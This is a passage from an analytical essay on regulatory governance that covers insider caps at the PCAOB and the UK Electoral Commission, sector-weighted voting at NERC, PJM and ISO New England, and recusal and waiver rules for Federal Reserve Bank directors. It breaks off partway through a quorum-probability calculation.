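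Appointment by three officials spreads control more widely than appointment by one, although a single party has held all three offices since 2003. Texas also has California's problem of a state that trades in the market, but on a smaller scale. The governor appoints the board of the Lower Colorado River Authority, a public agency that generates and sells power on ERCOT's grid.

### Capping the number of insiders

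Some legislatures let insiders serve but limit their number. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom discredited the profession's self-regulation. The Act requires that exactly two of the board's five members be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the board, at least five years must have passed since that person last practised.

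In addition to this cap, all five members must work full time, hold no other job, and take no share of an accounting firm's profits. They can still receive fixed continuing payments, such as a pension, from a former firm. The two accountants therefore bring professional knowledge, and perhaps professional sympathies, but hold no other position while they serve on the board.

Congress considered ending this arrangement in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into its parent agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Senate dropped the provision. The limit on the number of accountants on the board did not stop the SEC, which appoints the members, from replacing most of them at once in early 2026. It named a new chair and three other new members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of the accounting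 firm Ernst & Young.

The rule for members does not prevent conflicts of interest among the PCAOB's staff. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that it had used confidential PCAOB inspection plans. KPMG had obtained the plans through people it hired from the PCAOB and a contact who still worked there.

Parliament at first excluded people with recent party ties from the UK Electoral Commission, which regulates party finance and sets standards for elections, but later loosened the rule. When it created the Commission in 2000, it barred party members and anyone who had recently been a party officer, employee or significant donor. In 2007 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official ethics adviser, concluded that the Commission lacked practical experience of politics. Parliament responded with the Political Parties and Elections Act 2009,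 which reserves four places for people nominated by party leaders, three from the largest parties in the House of Commons and one from the smaller parties. The Commission has nine or ten members, so the nominees are a minority when every seat is full. The ban on recent party ties still applies to the other members.

The cap remains in force. The nominees come from competing parties and have little reason to vote together on a complaint against one party. They may more readily unite against a rule that would make fundraising harder for every party, as rival companies might unite against inspections. Ministers have also gained influence from outside the board through the Elections Act 2022, which lets them issue a policy statement, subject to Parliament's approval, that the Commission must take into account.

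A cap on insiders prevents them from blocking decisions only if enough other members are present. Suppose a decision needs a majority of those present. On the full PCAOB board, a majority is three, so the two accountants can neither pass nor block a measure by themselves. If one of the other three seats is vacant, a majority of four is still three, and the accountants can block anything they both oppose. On a ten-member Electoral Commission, the four party nominees cannot block a measure when everyone attends. If two independent members are absent, a majority of the remaining eight is five, and the nominees can block it, leaving aside any casting vote. Allensworth found that lay members were disproportionately absent from licensing boards, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

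### The cost in expertise

California's experience with the governor's board seems at first to support the expertise objection. FERC's auditors reported that most of the five members had no previous utility experience, and the operator's officers complained that the board did not understand some complex issues. The board had also stopped using formal committees, including the one responsible for audits.

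But the exclusion rule still allowed the governor to appoint people with experience, such as a retired engineer or the former head of another region's grid. By 2005, when none of the members had a tie to a stakeholder group, FERC judged that all of them appeared well qualified. The earlier shortage of knowledge was therefore due more to the governor's choices than to the ban on industry ties. The auditors also thought that even the inexperienced board had managed the crisis better than the stakeholder board, which had far more industry knowledge but struggled to reach decisions.

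A broad rule can still shrink the pool of candidates. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California argued in 2005 that few well-regarded people in the field would be free of financial ties to every electricity business in the country. It wanted the ban to cover only the western grid. FERC replied that the district had not shown that seats would be hard to fill, and offered to consider a narrower rule if they proved to be. This was reasonable, since the operator could see how many good candidates it lost before weakening the rule.

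PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, has found experienced people who have left their industry jobs. In May 2026 its members elected two of them to its board: Larry Bekkedahl, who had recently retired from an Oregon utility, and Charles Berardesco, a former general counsel of the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid (PJM, 2026). Bekkedahl's former employer is on the other side of the country, so PJM's decisions should have little effect on it. A narrow geographical ban makes such appointments easier than California's nationwide ban, which would exclude a retiree who kept shares in an old employer.

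Recruiting retirees works best in fields that change slowly. An engineer who ran a transmission network three years ago still understands most of what matters about it. Where methods change within months, much of a candidate's useful knowledge could be out of date after a two-year look-back. The regulator would then depend more on its staff and on industry advisers. FERC's order provided for such advisers through a committee open to every stakeholder except the state and its agencies. Committee members could inform the board but not vote on its decisions.

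The British reversal is the best evidence that complete exclusion can go too far, although the knowledge missing there, of how parties and campaigns work, is hard to learn without taking part. Exclusion can also reduce expertise, as Cooper and Golec found after the FDA lost its conflicted advisers. But the FDA needed specialists in particular diseases, many of whom drug companies also wanted to hire, while a grid operator can choose from a wider range of backgrounds. ROWE's selection criteria, for example, included regulation, system operations, wholesale markets and finance, according to the West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative's April update.

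### Control by whoever appoints

The objection about appointments is stronger. A ban on ties to regulated firms doesn't prevent a member from being loyal to the governor who chose her, and in California the governor's administration was the largest buyer in the market. A good exclusion rule should therefore also cover ties to the appointing authority. If the state trades in the market, its employees have a stake in the board's decisions, just as a utility's employees do.

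Letting the industry choose the board creates the opposite problem. At PJM, the companies that use the grid elect the board from candidates proposed by a committee that includes a representative of each of five industry sectors. The companies do not instruct directors on each vote, but directors need their support to be re-elected. A stakeholder vote may still suit a grid operator better than a safety regulator, because buyers and sellers of electricity want different prices and can check one another, while the firms subject to a safety rule may all want it weaker.

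Legislatures can reduce the appointer's control by dividing the choice among several parties. A search firm or nominating committee can draw up a short list, an elected official can choose from it, and a second body can confirm the choice. The list limits the official only if she has to choose from it, and California's governor does not have to. Wisconsin limited the choice by profession, filling its former election board with retired judges. Fixed and staggered terms also help, because a newly elected governor inherits most of the board.

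Protection from removal may matter as much as the method of appointment. In 2002 FERC described the California board as serving at the governor's pleasure. In 2005 FERC noted that the operator's bylaws allowed removal only by a two-thirds vote of the board with the approval of the state oversight authority. A member whom the governor cannot dismiss has less to fear from voting against his wishes, although she may still want reappointment. A single, non-renewable term would remove that incentive, but the board would lose experienced members sooner.

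## Dividing votes among industry sectors

A legislature can also let industry members stay on the regulator but limit the voting power of any one group. Under sector-weighted voting, each sector of an industry, such as power plant owners or large customers, has a fixed share of the total vote regardless of how many voters it contains, so a sector of 250 companies has no more voting power than a sector of ten. Members still vote on rules that bind their employers, and the system relies on the other sectors to outvote them.

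The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) uses this method to write the technical standards meant to prevent blackouts in the United States and much of Canada. NERC is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that finances it, usually under a public agency's oversight. Utilities founded it in 1968 to set voluntary standards. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress authorised mandatory standards under FERC's supervision, and in 2006 FERC chose NERC to write them.

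### The two-sector and one-sector test

FERC's test for a balanced vote at NERC is that no two sectors should be able to control a decision and no single sector should be able to defeat one. Congress did not write this test into section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which requires only "fair stakeholder representation" in choosing directors, "balanced decisionmaking" in committees and a "balance of interests" in developing standards.

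The test comes from Order No. 672 (2006), FERC's rule implementing section 215. FERC compared the test to a similar one from 1999 for the boards of regional grid operators. The order lets NERC depart from the test if NERC "adequately explains why it cannot apply these principles".

NERC's draft rules said that no single interest could dominate the writing of regional standards, which left two interests free to do so together. FERC told NERC to correct this in its *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006). NERC objected to applying such a limit to every committee. Its committee on protecting critical infrastructure needed specialists in computer and physical security, most of whom worked for large organisations, and filling its seats by sector would have excluded some of them.

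The arithmetic behind the test is short. Suppose *k* sectors have equal shares of the vote and a measure needs a share *t* to pass. Two sectors together hold 2/*k*, so they cannot pass a measure alone if:

2/*k* < *t*

If one sector votes no and all the others vote yes, the measure gets 1 − 1/*k* of the vote. The lone sector therefore has no veto if:

1 − 1/*k* ≥ *t*

NERC requires a two-thirds vote (*t* = 2/3). At that threshold, the first condition requires more than three sectors and the second requires at least three, so a board with four or more sectors passes the test.

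But the test does not stop two sectors from blocking a measure together. Preventing this requires 1 − 2/*k* to be at least *t*, where *k* is the number of sectors, each with an equal share of the votes, and *t* is the share needed to pass a measure. At a two-thirds threshold, that takes at least six sectors. With four or five, any two can block a measure. With ten, seven sectors can pass a measure and four can block it.

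When sectors hold unequal shares of the vote, the two largest together must hold less than *t*, the share needed to pass a measure, so that no two sectors can pass one alone. The largest must hold no more than 1 − *t*, so that it cannot block a measure alone. A sector with a small share may have less influence than its share suggests. In a 2009 order, FERC described a plan for regional standards in Texas that gave seven sectors one vote each and ERCOT, the grid operator, a quarter of a vote. A standard needed 4.83 of the 7.25 votes. ERCOT's vote can affect the result only if a sector splits its vote, because when every sector votes as a bloc, five sectors can pass a standard without ERCOT and four fall short even with its support.

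### A NERC ballot step by step

NERC has ten sectors, which it calls segments. Anyone with an interest in grid reliability can register to vote in at least one. A committee with two elected representatives from each segment manages the drafting of standards, according to NERC's *Nominations and Elections*. Those who sign up to vote on a particular draft form its ballot pool.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes this invented ballot:

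| Segment | Yes | No | Abstained | No ballot returned | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 2. Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 3. Utilities serving customers | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0.632 |
| 4. Utilities dependent on others' lines | 50 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 5. Generators | 7 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.412 |
| 6. Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
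| 7. Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not counted |
| 8. Small electricity users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | not counted |
| 9. Governments and regulators | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 10. Regional reliability bodies | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |

NERC first checks the quorum. At least 75 percent of the pool must return a ballot, and here 480 of 496 (96.8 percent) did. Abstentions count towards the quorum but not the result.

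Next, NERC divides each segment's yes votes by its yes and no votes combined. Transmission owners, for example, voted 200 to 40, which gives 200/240, or 0.833. Nobody in the two segments of electricity users voted yes or no, so NERC leaves those segments out. The other eight shares add up to 5.491, and dividing by eight gives 0.686, or 68.6 percent. That is above two-thirds, so the standard passes. Counting every vote equally would have given a higher figure, 74.9 percent, because transmission owners were both the largest group and the most favourable.

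The standard passes only narrowly, since the total across the eight segments must reach 5.333. If two of the ten grid operators switched from yes to no, the total would fall by 0.2 and the standard would fail. It would take 38 transmission owners switching their votes to have the same effect. This inequality is deliberate, but it gives the few voters in a small segment a lot of power.

NERC limited that power after observing more than 30 ballots. FERC's *Order on Petitions for Rehearing and Clarification* (2006) recounts NERC's finding that a voter alone in a segment sometimes had 11 percent of the total vote, while a voter in a crowded segment had 0.2 percent. Under the revised rule, a segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a segment vote per voter. When all ten segments have at least ten voters, no voter has more than 1 percent of the total.

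This cap can undermine the sector test when turnout is uneven. Suppose two segments have at least ten voters each and the other eight have one voter each. The total weight is 2.8, of which the two larger segments hold 2, or 71 percent. Together they can pass a standard, and either can veto one, because the other nine segments hold only 64 percent. Having ten segments is therefore not enough, and someone has to persuade members of the smaller segments to vote.

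The quorum has another weakness because it counts ballots across the whole pool. In the example, 125 missing ballots would take turnout below 75 percent. Half of the 250 transmission owners could therefore prevent a valid vote by not voting, even on a standard that every voter in the other segments supported. The whole segment could not defeat such a standard by voting no.

### Who sits in the segments

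A sector test works only as well as the boundaries between sectors. Power companies and marketers make up five of NERC's ten segments (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6). Voting together, they can block any standard but cannot pass one. The three segments of electricity users and governments can neither block nor pass a standard without votes from other segments. A safety rule that raises costs for every kind of power company could therefore fail even though no single sector has a veto.

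Some in the industry had the opposite worry. In 2006 Florida's reliability council complained that, under the nine-segment system NERC then proposed, users and governments had a third of the vote but made up only 9 percent of registered voters. An Indiana utility added that voters who did not have to obey a standard might ignore its costs. FERC answered that complaints from both directions suggested the balance was fair. This is weak evidence, since both sides would probably complain about any division that gave them less than they wanted.

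A more serious problem is that one company can vote in several segments. A utility that owns power lines, runs power plants and sells to households qualifies for at least three. NERC defended this by arguing that a standard affects each line of business differently, so experts from each should vote. Alcoa, an aluminium maker that buys a lot of electricity, replied that affiliates would follow the interests of the whole corporation.

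FERC accepted NERC's rule, but Alcoa's point weakens the sector test, which depends on different sectors having different interests. A group of utilities that votes in four of the ten segments and casts more than five-sixths of the votes in each controls over a third of the total and can block any standard. NERC applies a stricter rule to the committee that elects its trustees, where a corporation and all its affiliates may join only one sector.

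FERC also had to decide whether NERC's regional bodies should vote. These bodies enforce the standards under authority that NERC delegates to them, so by voting for trustees they help choose their own supervisors. NERC first proposed giving them eight of about 32 votes on the electing committee, but FERC had it reduce their share, and NERC settled on two. Alcoa and a group of large industrial users wanted the regional bodies to have no votes because of the conflict of interest. FERC replied that the regional bodies could no longer control the outcome. They cannot do so alone, but their two votes can still decide a close election.

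### When a ballot fails

If a ballot fails, the existing standard stays in force, or the subject remains without one. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a given subject, and can return one it disapproves of, but it cannot write the standard itself. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article in the Energy Law Journal, approves of that limit but warns that it would be "an empty gesture" if FERC ordered changes to most standards, because that much control would make self-regulation a formality.

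The limit also lets industry voters resist a public regulator. In 2010 FERC found that the balloting process had prevented NERC from fully obeying an order to revise FAC-008-1, a standard for how utilities rate the capacity of their equipment. FERC ordered NERC to change the process.

Ballots have continued to fail. A standard on checking computer models of generating equipment got 26.05 percent approval in a ballot recorded in January 2023 and 43.85 percent that July, according to Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. The increase suggests that redrafting had won some support, though far from enough. RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened Ballots* reports that voters also twice rejected a standard for protecting power plants in cold weather, after which the committee in charge approved a shorter voting period for another attempt.

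A board of trustees above the ballot body must adopt every standard before it goes to FERC. Under the plan that FERC approved in 2006, the board had ten independent trustees and NERC's president. An independent trustee could not work for a NERC member or for anyone who might reasonably seem to have a direct financial interest in the board's decisions. The members' committee elected the trustees by a two-thirds vote, but a nominating committee, made up largely of sitting trustees, chose the candidates. Some members feared that the board would choose its own successors. FERC thought the election was a sufficient check, although members would have had more influence if they could also nominate candidates.

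After the 2010 dispute, NERC gave the trustees special powers under section 321 of its rules. If voters reject a standard written to meet a government regulator's order, the trustees can call a public technical conference and require another ballot within 45 days. If approval on that ballot is at least 60 percent but less than two-thirds, the trustees may consider adopting the standard anyway. If the ordinary process still doesn't produce a standard that meets the order, they can have one drafted and send it to FERC themselves.

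The trustees first used this power in August 2024. FERC had ordered new rules for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, some of which had disconnected from the grid during brief disturbances. Voters rejected a standard requiring these facilities to stay connected, and a November deadline was approaching. After a two-day conference, NERC revised the draft and widened the exemptions for existing equipment, and voters approved it that October. The trustees therefore did not have to overrule the industry. The prospect of being overruled may have helped change the vote, but the wider exemptions could also explain it.

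Section 321 applies only when a government regulator has already ordered action. If NERC's staff discover a new danger that FERC has not addressed, voters can still reject a standard to address it without triggering the trustees' special power.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

NERC's trustees created a task force to speed up the whole process because new risks to the grid were appearing faster than the industry could write standards for them. In a July 2025 white paper (NERC, 2025), the task force said its final recommendations were due in February 2026. NERC then drafted changes to its rules and its standards manual. Texas RE listed a comment period from 26 August to 26 October 2026, with voting over the last ten days.

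According to NAES, a company that operates power plants, the plan merges some voting segments and replaces the large ballot pool formed for each standard with a smaller group. Some utilities fear that faster drafting will produce standards that need correcting later. They also expect their experts to have more work early in the process and shorter review periods.

Merging segments could also change who can block a standard. If NERC kept the two-thirds threshold and equal shares but had fewer than six segments, two together could block a standard, compared with four of the ten now. A smaller voting group might reduce thin turnout, but it would make the selection of each voter more important. The existing segments also vote on the manual, which gives them a say over changes to their own power. FERC must also approve changes to NERC's rules, and section 215 allows it to propose changes itself.

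### Whether incumbents still shape the standards

Macey, Welton and Wiseman, in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), argue that NERC favours established companies despite its balanced voting. They accept that self-regulation worked fairly well when regulated monopolies ran almost the whole electricity system. A monopoly could recover the cost of reliable equipment from its customers, and it had reason to watch its neighbours because their failures could black out its own territory. Regulators also knew which utility to blame when something went wrong.

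Competition and the growth of renewable energy have weakened those conditions. Many companies now share responsibility for reliable supply, and a competitive generator cannot simply pass the cost of extra reliability to captive customers. NERC still relies on utilities for much of its data and modelling. The people who provide it often work for firms that own coal, gas or nuclear plants, so they may know more about strengthening those plants than about batteries or programs that pay customers to use less power. Macey and colleagues conclude that outdated standards help justify market rules that protect fossil fuel companies, and they want more direct government oversight.

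This kind of influence can operate before anyone votes. Sector-weighted voting limits who can win a ballot but has less effect on what goes into the draft. If a drafting team considers only ways to keep large power plants running, because its members know those best, ten perfectly balanced segments can reject the draft but cannot vote for a battery option it leaves out.

NERC defended its weighted voting to FERC in 2006, saying that every affected company and customer could take part in developing and voting on standards, and that no single interest could dominate. It said the system had already produced a sound body of standards and had the support of most of its stakeholders. Schneider and Trotta also defended the system in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Resilience* (2018), warning that emergency action by the US Department of Energy to support coal and nuclear plants would replace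 a balance of stakeholder interests with a decision by the executive alone. Their law firm represented large public power companies in the related proceedings, though they wrote in their own names.

The warning is somewhat persuasive, because the government action they opposed would have favoured established coal and nuclear plants. More government control would not necessarily have helped newer technologies. Macey and colleagues also acknowledge that NERC has considerable expertise and has issued revised standards for winter weather. Their case would be stronger if they compared drafts to show which proposals from newer companies the drafting teams dropped and why. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell bias towards incumbents from honest disagreement about how to keep the grid stable.

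### PJM's five sectors

PJM, the grid operator whose members elect its board, has fewer sectors. The five are transmission owners, generation owners, other suppliers, electricity distributors and end-use customers. Its senior committees need two-thirds of the sector-weighted vote to pass a measure. PJM passes FERC's test because two sectors hold only 2/5 of the vote, too little to pass anything, and if one sector votes no, the other four still have 4/5. But if two sectors vote no, the measure fails because the remaining 3/5 is less than two-thirds.

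In November 2025 PJM's members voted on about a dozen plans for connecting data centres and other very large electricity users, but none won two-thirds of the vote. In 2023 members had also failed to agree on any of about 20 plans for changing PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available. Both times the board went ahead with its own plan. It announced its decision on large users in January 2026.

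The board could do this because it controls changes to PJM's tariff, which contains the capacity market rules, and members only advise on those changes. But the board needs the members' consent to propose an ordinary amendment to PJM's operating agreement. Without that consent, PJM has to convince FERC that the existing terms are unjust or unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that new terms are acceptable. A failed member vote can therefore protect existing rules in the operating agreement but not those in the tariff.

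The wider dispute over PJM's governance grew after capacity prices rose about ninefold in a July 2024 auction. In May 2025 the members refused to re-elect two directors, including the chair. Governors of several states in PJM's territory asked for a role in filling the vacancies, and in September they formed a group to jointly press PJM. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, threatened to withdraw his state from PJM. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors called on PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants, with data centre companies bearing much of the cost.

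Governors and state utility commissions have no sector of their own at PJM, although state consumer advocates can vote with the end-use customers. If the states were given a sixth sector, all six had equal shares, and the threshold stayed at two-thirds, two sectors could no longer block a measure. The change would also bring elected officials into decisions about prices in a market where their states' consumers and power companies have opposing interests.

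### New England's jump ball

New England's grid operator, ISO New England, consults a committee of market participants divided into six sectors. If the operator wants to change a market rule and at least 60 percent of the committee's weighted vote supports a different version, the operator must file both versions with FERC. People in the industry call this a "jump ball", after the basketball throw that gives both teams an equal chance at the ball.

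FERC normally has to accept a utility's proposal if it is just and reasonable, even when someone else has a better idea. In a jump ball, neither version has priority, so FERC can choose the one it prefers or combine parts of both.

Suppose the operator proposes fines for power plants that fail during shortages, and generators persuade enough other sectors to support smaller fines. The generators have an interest in the result, but their votes only put the alternative before FERC and cannot impose it. If no plan wins 60 percent support from the members, the operator still files its own plan alone.

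In 2014, a dispute over payments for performance during shortages reached FERC this way. FERC found that neither side had justified its proposal as filed. It ordered a modified version of the operator's plan that included higher shortage prices from the members' plan. In 2020, the two sides filed competing plans for securing enough energy in winter, and FERC rejected both, so the existing rules stayed in place.

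The operator also keeps control of the agenda, since members can use the jump ball only when the operator proposes a change to the market rules. And FERC has to understand two complicated designs well enough to choose between them, usually within 60 days. The commissioners also need a majority to decide, and they have sometimes tied when there was an even number of them.

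## Recusal and what happens when too few members remain

Recusal lets a member with a conflict keep her seat and withdraw only from decisions that affect her outside interests, so the board can still use her knowledge in other decisions. This works well when conflicts are rare and involve one member at a time, but when several members share a conflict, their withdrawals can leave the board without a quorum.

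### How a recusal works

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code is the main conflict-of-interest law for federal officials. Congress passed it in 1962 and extended it to the directors of the regional Federal Reserve Banks in 1977. An official commits a crime if she takes part "personally and substantially" in a matter knowing that she, or someone the law links to her, has a financial interest in it.

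Recusal depends first on disclosure. Section 208 does not require officials to report their investments regularly, although other federal laws require many of them to. Reserve Bank directors face lighter requirements. *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the Reserve Banks did not ask directors for regular financial disclosures and relied on them to report their own conflicts. Officials at the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the Reserve Banks, told the auditors that they considered directors' service a civic duty and did not want to make it burdensome.

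Section 208 treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and general partners as her own. It does the same for any organisation where she is an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, and for anyone she is negotiating with for a job. A member who works for a regulated company must therefore withdraw from a decision that affects its profits, even if her salary would stay the same. The section does not cover the interests of parents, siblings, adult children or former employers.

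According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), which summarises the regulations under section 208, an official must withdraw only if a matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests. A fine against her employer clearly would have such an effect, but a study that might lead to new rules in ten years probably would not. The matter must also be "particular", a term that covers even a rule for a single industry. An official with shares in a meat packing company therefore could not help write a rule for meat packing plants.

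Under section 208 the official is the first to apply the test, often with advice from an ethics officer, and she risks prosecution if she gets it wrong. That risk seems small. A page on *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* from TRAC, a research centre that collects federal enforcement data, showed two prosecutions under the section in the 2026 fiscal year as of August. Officials may be obeying the law, or prosecutors may rarely learn of violations.

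Some boards let the other members decide whether a member with a conflict can take part. At the time of the GAO audit, the Reserve Bank of Australia did this on most issues other than monetary policy and financial stability. On those two, members could take part despite a conflict as long as they declared their interests to the country's treasurer each year. Colleagues understand the board's business, but they may also care about the result of a decision, and excluding one member can change that result.

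Section 208 covers advice and recommendations as well as votes, so a recused member cannot argue for her employer's position and then leave before the vote. But the section does not stop her from reading the board's papers, so unless another rule does, she could still learn what the board plans to do about her employer's competitors. This matters at the Reserve Banks because Adams's study suggests that part of the value of a seat there is information. According to the Federal Reserve's *Are the Reserve Banks' boards of directors involved in banking supervision matters?*, Reserve Banks may not give any director confidential supervisory information, or consult directors about examination ratings, enforcement or banks' applications.

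### When an official can get a waiver

A waiver lets an official take part despite a conflict. Under section 208, she must first fully disclose the interest to the official who appointed her, and that official must find in writing that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The Federal Reserve Board decides for directors elected by banks, who have no appointing official. US officials working on AI policy have received waivers under this section. The public can request a copy of a waiver, though the agency may withhold some information.

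This test concerns the size of the conflict. Under the Office of Government Ethics' regulations, the person deciding whether to grant a waiver may also consider the need for the official's services, but must still find that the interest is not too substantial. Congress set a different test for members of federal advisory committees, who can receive a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A regulator that cannot form a quorum without a heavily conflicted member therefore cannot justify an individual waiver solely by its need for her, while an advisory committee could if the need were great enough.

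The Office of Government Ethics can also exempt a category of interests by regulation if they are too remote or small to matter. Its exemptions for Reserve Bank directors are much broader than that standard suggests. Directors may vote on the interest rates the Reserve Banks charge member banks, on monetary policy and other matters of broad applicability, and on loans to healthy banks. The officials who wrote these exemptions recognised that at least some directors would probably have financial interests that conflicted with the duties Congress had given them.

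Publishing a waiver lets outsiders judge whether it was reasonable. The New York Fed did this for William Dudley, who became its president in January 2009. Its board released privileged legal communications along with his waivers so that people could evaluate them fully. Disclosing a waiver only after a scandal is less useful, because outsiders could not object while the official was taking part.

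### Three classes of director at the Federal Reserve Banks

Each of the twelve Reserve Banks has nine directors in three classes. Banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, called member banks, elect six. The Federal Reserve Board appoints the other three and chooses the chair from those three.

| Class | Seats | Chosen by | Represents | May work for a bank | May own bank shares | Helps appoint the Reserve Bank's president |
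|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Member banks | Member banks | Yes | Yes | No, since 2010 |
| B | 3 | Member banks | The public | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3 | Federal Reserve Board | The public | No | No | Yes |

Small, medium and large member banks vote as separate groups, and each group elects one class A and one class B director. This keeps the largest banks from filling every elected seat, but it does not make the class B directors independent of the industry, because banks still choose them even though they represent the public.

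The directors are less powerful than an ordinary company's board. They oversee the Reserve Bank's management, report on the regional economy and vote every two weeks on the discount rate, the interest rate on its loans to banks. The Federal Reserve Board must approve that rate. Staff at the Reserve Banks supervise commercial banks under authority delegated by the Federal Reserve Board and report to it through the Reserve Bank's president. A banker who serves as a director therefore does not vote on her own bank's examination, but until 2010 she helped choose the president whose staff carried it out.

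### Stephen Friedman and Goldman Sachs

Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, became a class C director and chair of the New York Fed in January 2008 while still sitting on Goldman's board and owning its shares. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank outside the Fed's supervision. On 21 September 2008, the Federal Reserve Board approved Goldman's application to become a bank holding company, which brought it under the Fed's supervision. The Board's policy then barred Friedman from serving as a class C director, although his job and original investment had not changed.

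The New York Fed asked for a waiver in October. It already had one empty seat and thought finding a new chair during the crisis would be hard. By late November it also expected to lose its president, Timothy Geithner, who was about to become Treasury secretary. As chair, Friedman would lead the search for a successor.

In December Friedman asked about the request, and the New York Fed's general counsel told him to treat the eligibility rules as suspended until the Federal Reserve Board decided. The Board granted a one-year waiver on 21 January 2009 without knowing that he had meanwhile acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan. He resigned in May, and Central Banking's *Fed toughens rules on directors' links with banks* connects his resignation to the discovery of the share purchases.

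Friedman's waiver let him keep a seat for which he was ineligible. It was separate from a section 208 waiver, which lets an official take part in a particular matter. Recusal from matters that named Goldman would not have solved the whole problem, because the next president's staff would supervise Goldman every day. The case for keeping him was that a crisis is a bad time to replace a chair. That could have justified a short waiver with a ban on further share purchases, but the Board apparently imposed no such ban. The New York Fed had also requested the waiver without consulting its full board, and one of its officials later told GAO that this was a mistake.

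Recusal was also difficult for the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, who was a class B director of the New York Fed as his firm neared collapse. The New York Fed's president and chair feared that his withdrawal from board meetings might not be enough to address the appearance of a conflict, but that a public resignation could alarm investors and hasten Lehman's collapse. The chief executive resigned from the board before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. A visible recusal can reveal confidential information, such as how much trouble a company is in, so a board may need a way to replace a member without immediately announcing why.

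### What the GAO audit found and did not find

Congress ordered the audit in the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. GAO read the minutes of all twelve boards from November 2007 to October 2010 and interviewed directors and officials at every Reserve Bank. It also surveyed the 105 directors who served throughout 2010, of whom 91 replied.

The auditors identified at least 18 current and former directors, from nine Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that had used the Fed's emergency lending programmes. Fifteen were class A directors. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive sat on the New York Fed's board while his bank borrowed under the programmes and also acted as a clearing bank for them. These figures do not show that the ties affected any loan.

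GAO found no evidence that the boards took part in authorising the programmes, setting their terms or approving borrowers. It also did not find that directors had received inside information about the programmes, since the minutes suggested that the boards discussed them only after they were publicly announced. Borrowers with ties to directors received the same terms as others, and GAO found no systematic favouritism towards particular eligible institutions.

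The audit is strong evidence about formal decisions but weaker evidence about private conversations. New York Fed staff consulted some directors in their capacity as company executives while designing the programmes. They spoke to General Electric, whose chief executive was a class B director, about supporting the market for commercial paper, short-term company debt that General Electric issued in large amounts. The New York Fed argued that giving information as a company executive was not official participation under section 208, and said that it contacted firms whether or not they had an executive on its board. It may have needed the information, but board minutes cannot show whether an executive who is also a director gets a more sympathetic hearing in private.

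The audit also found that only the New York Fed had a formal process for reviewing waiver requests, and that the bylaws of eight of the twelve Reserve Banks did not explain the directors' role in supervision. GAO recommended that every Reserve Bank adopt a waiver process and document the directors' role, and that the Federal Reserve Board consider making waivers public. It also called for publishing the main governance documents and searching more widely for directors.

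The Federal Reserve Board agreed that the recommendations had merit and promised to work on them. It pointed out that in 2009 it had adopted a process for waiving its eligibility policy, and said it would consider a waiver process for its conduct guide. It promised only to consider publishing waivers, taking directors' privacy into account.

### The rules since Dodd-Frank

Before Dodd-Frank, all nine directors of a Reserve Bank appointed its president, subject to the Federal Reserve Board's approval. The Act took that vote away from the three class A directors. In effect, it permanently recused these bankers from that decision, without a case-by-case test or any need for them to admit a conflict.

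The change reduced the banks' influence but did not end it. Three of the six directors who appoint the president are class B directors, whom the member banks elect. If a majority of the six must agree, the three class B directors cannot choose a president alone, but together they can block one. Some people suggested to GAO that the Federal Reserve Board should appoint the class B directors as well, or add three more appointed directors to each board. Critics said the first idea would shift power from the regions to Washington. Larger boards would have more seats to fill, and some directors thought members might attend less if each contribution seemed less important.

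Section 208 and its exemptions still apply to all nine directors. The Federal Reserve Board has also set a deadline for resolving conflicts like Friedman's. Under a policy the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that November, a class B or C director whose company becomes a bank holding company has 60 days to leave the company or the Reserve Bank's board. A class C director who owns shares in such a company has 60 days to sell them or resign. Until the conflict ends, the director must withdraw from all her duties at the Reserve Bank, and a director who owns shares may not buy more. The 60 days begin when the director learns of the problem or when the Federal Reserve Board informs the Reserve Bank, whichever comes first.

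Class A directors sit on the boards but may not help select, appoint or set the pay of the officers mainly responsible for supervision. The Fed combines permanent bans on the most sensitive decisions with exemptions for the industry-wide matters that the boards exist to discuss. Those exemptions are safer than they would be on a board with the final say, because the Federal Reserve Board can reject a discount rate. Directors can usually serve no more than two full three-year terms, or seven consecutive years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Overview*.

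### The chance of losing a quorum

Suppose a board has nine members, needs five for a quorum, and never counts a recused member towards it. The board cannot decide if five or more members are conflicted. If each member has a conflict with probability *p*, and one member's conflict makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance of losing the quorum is:

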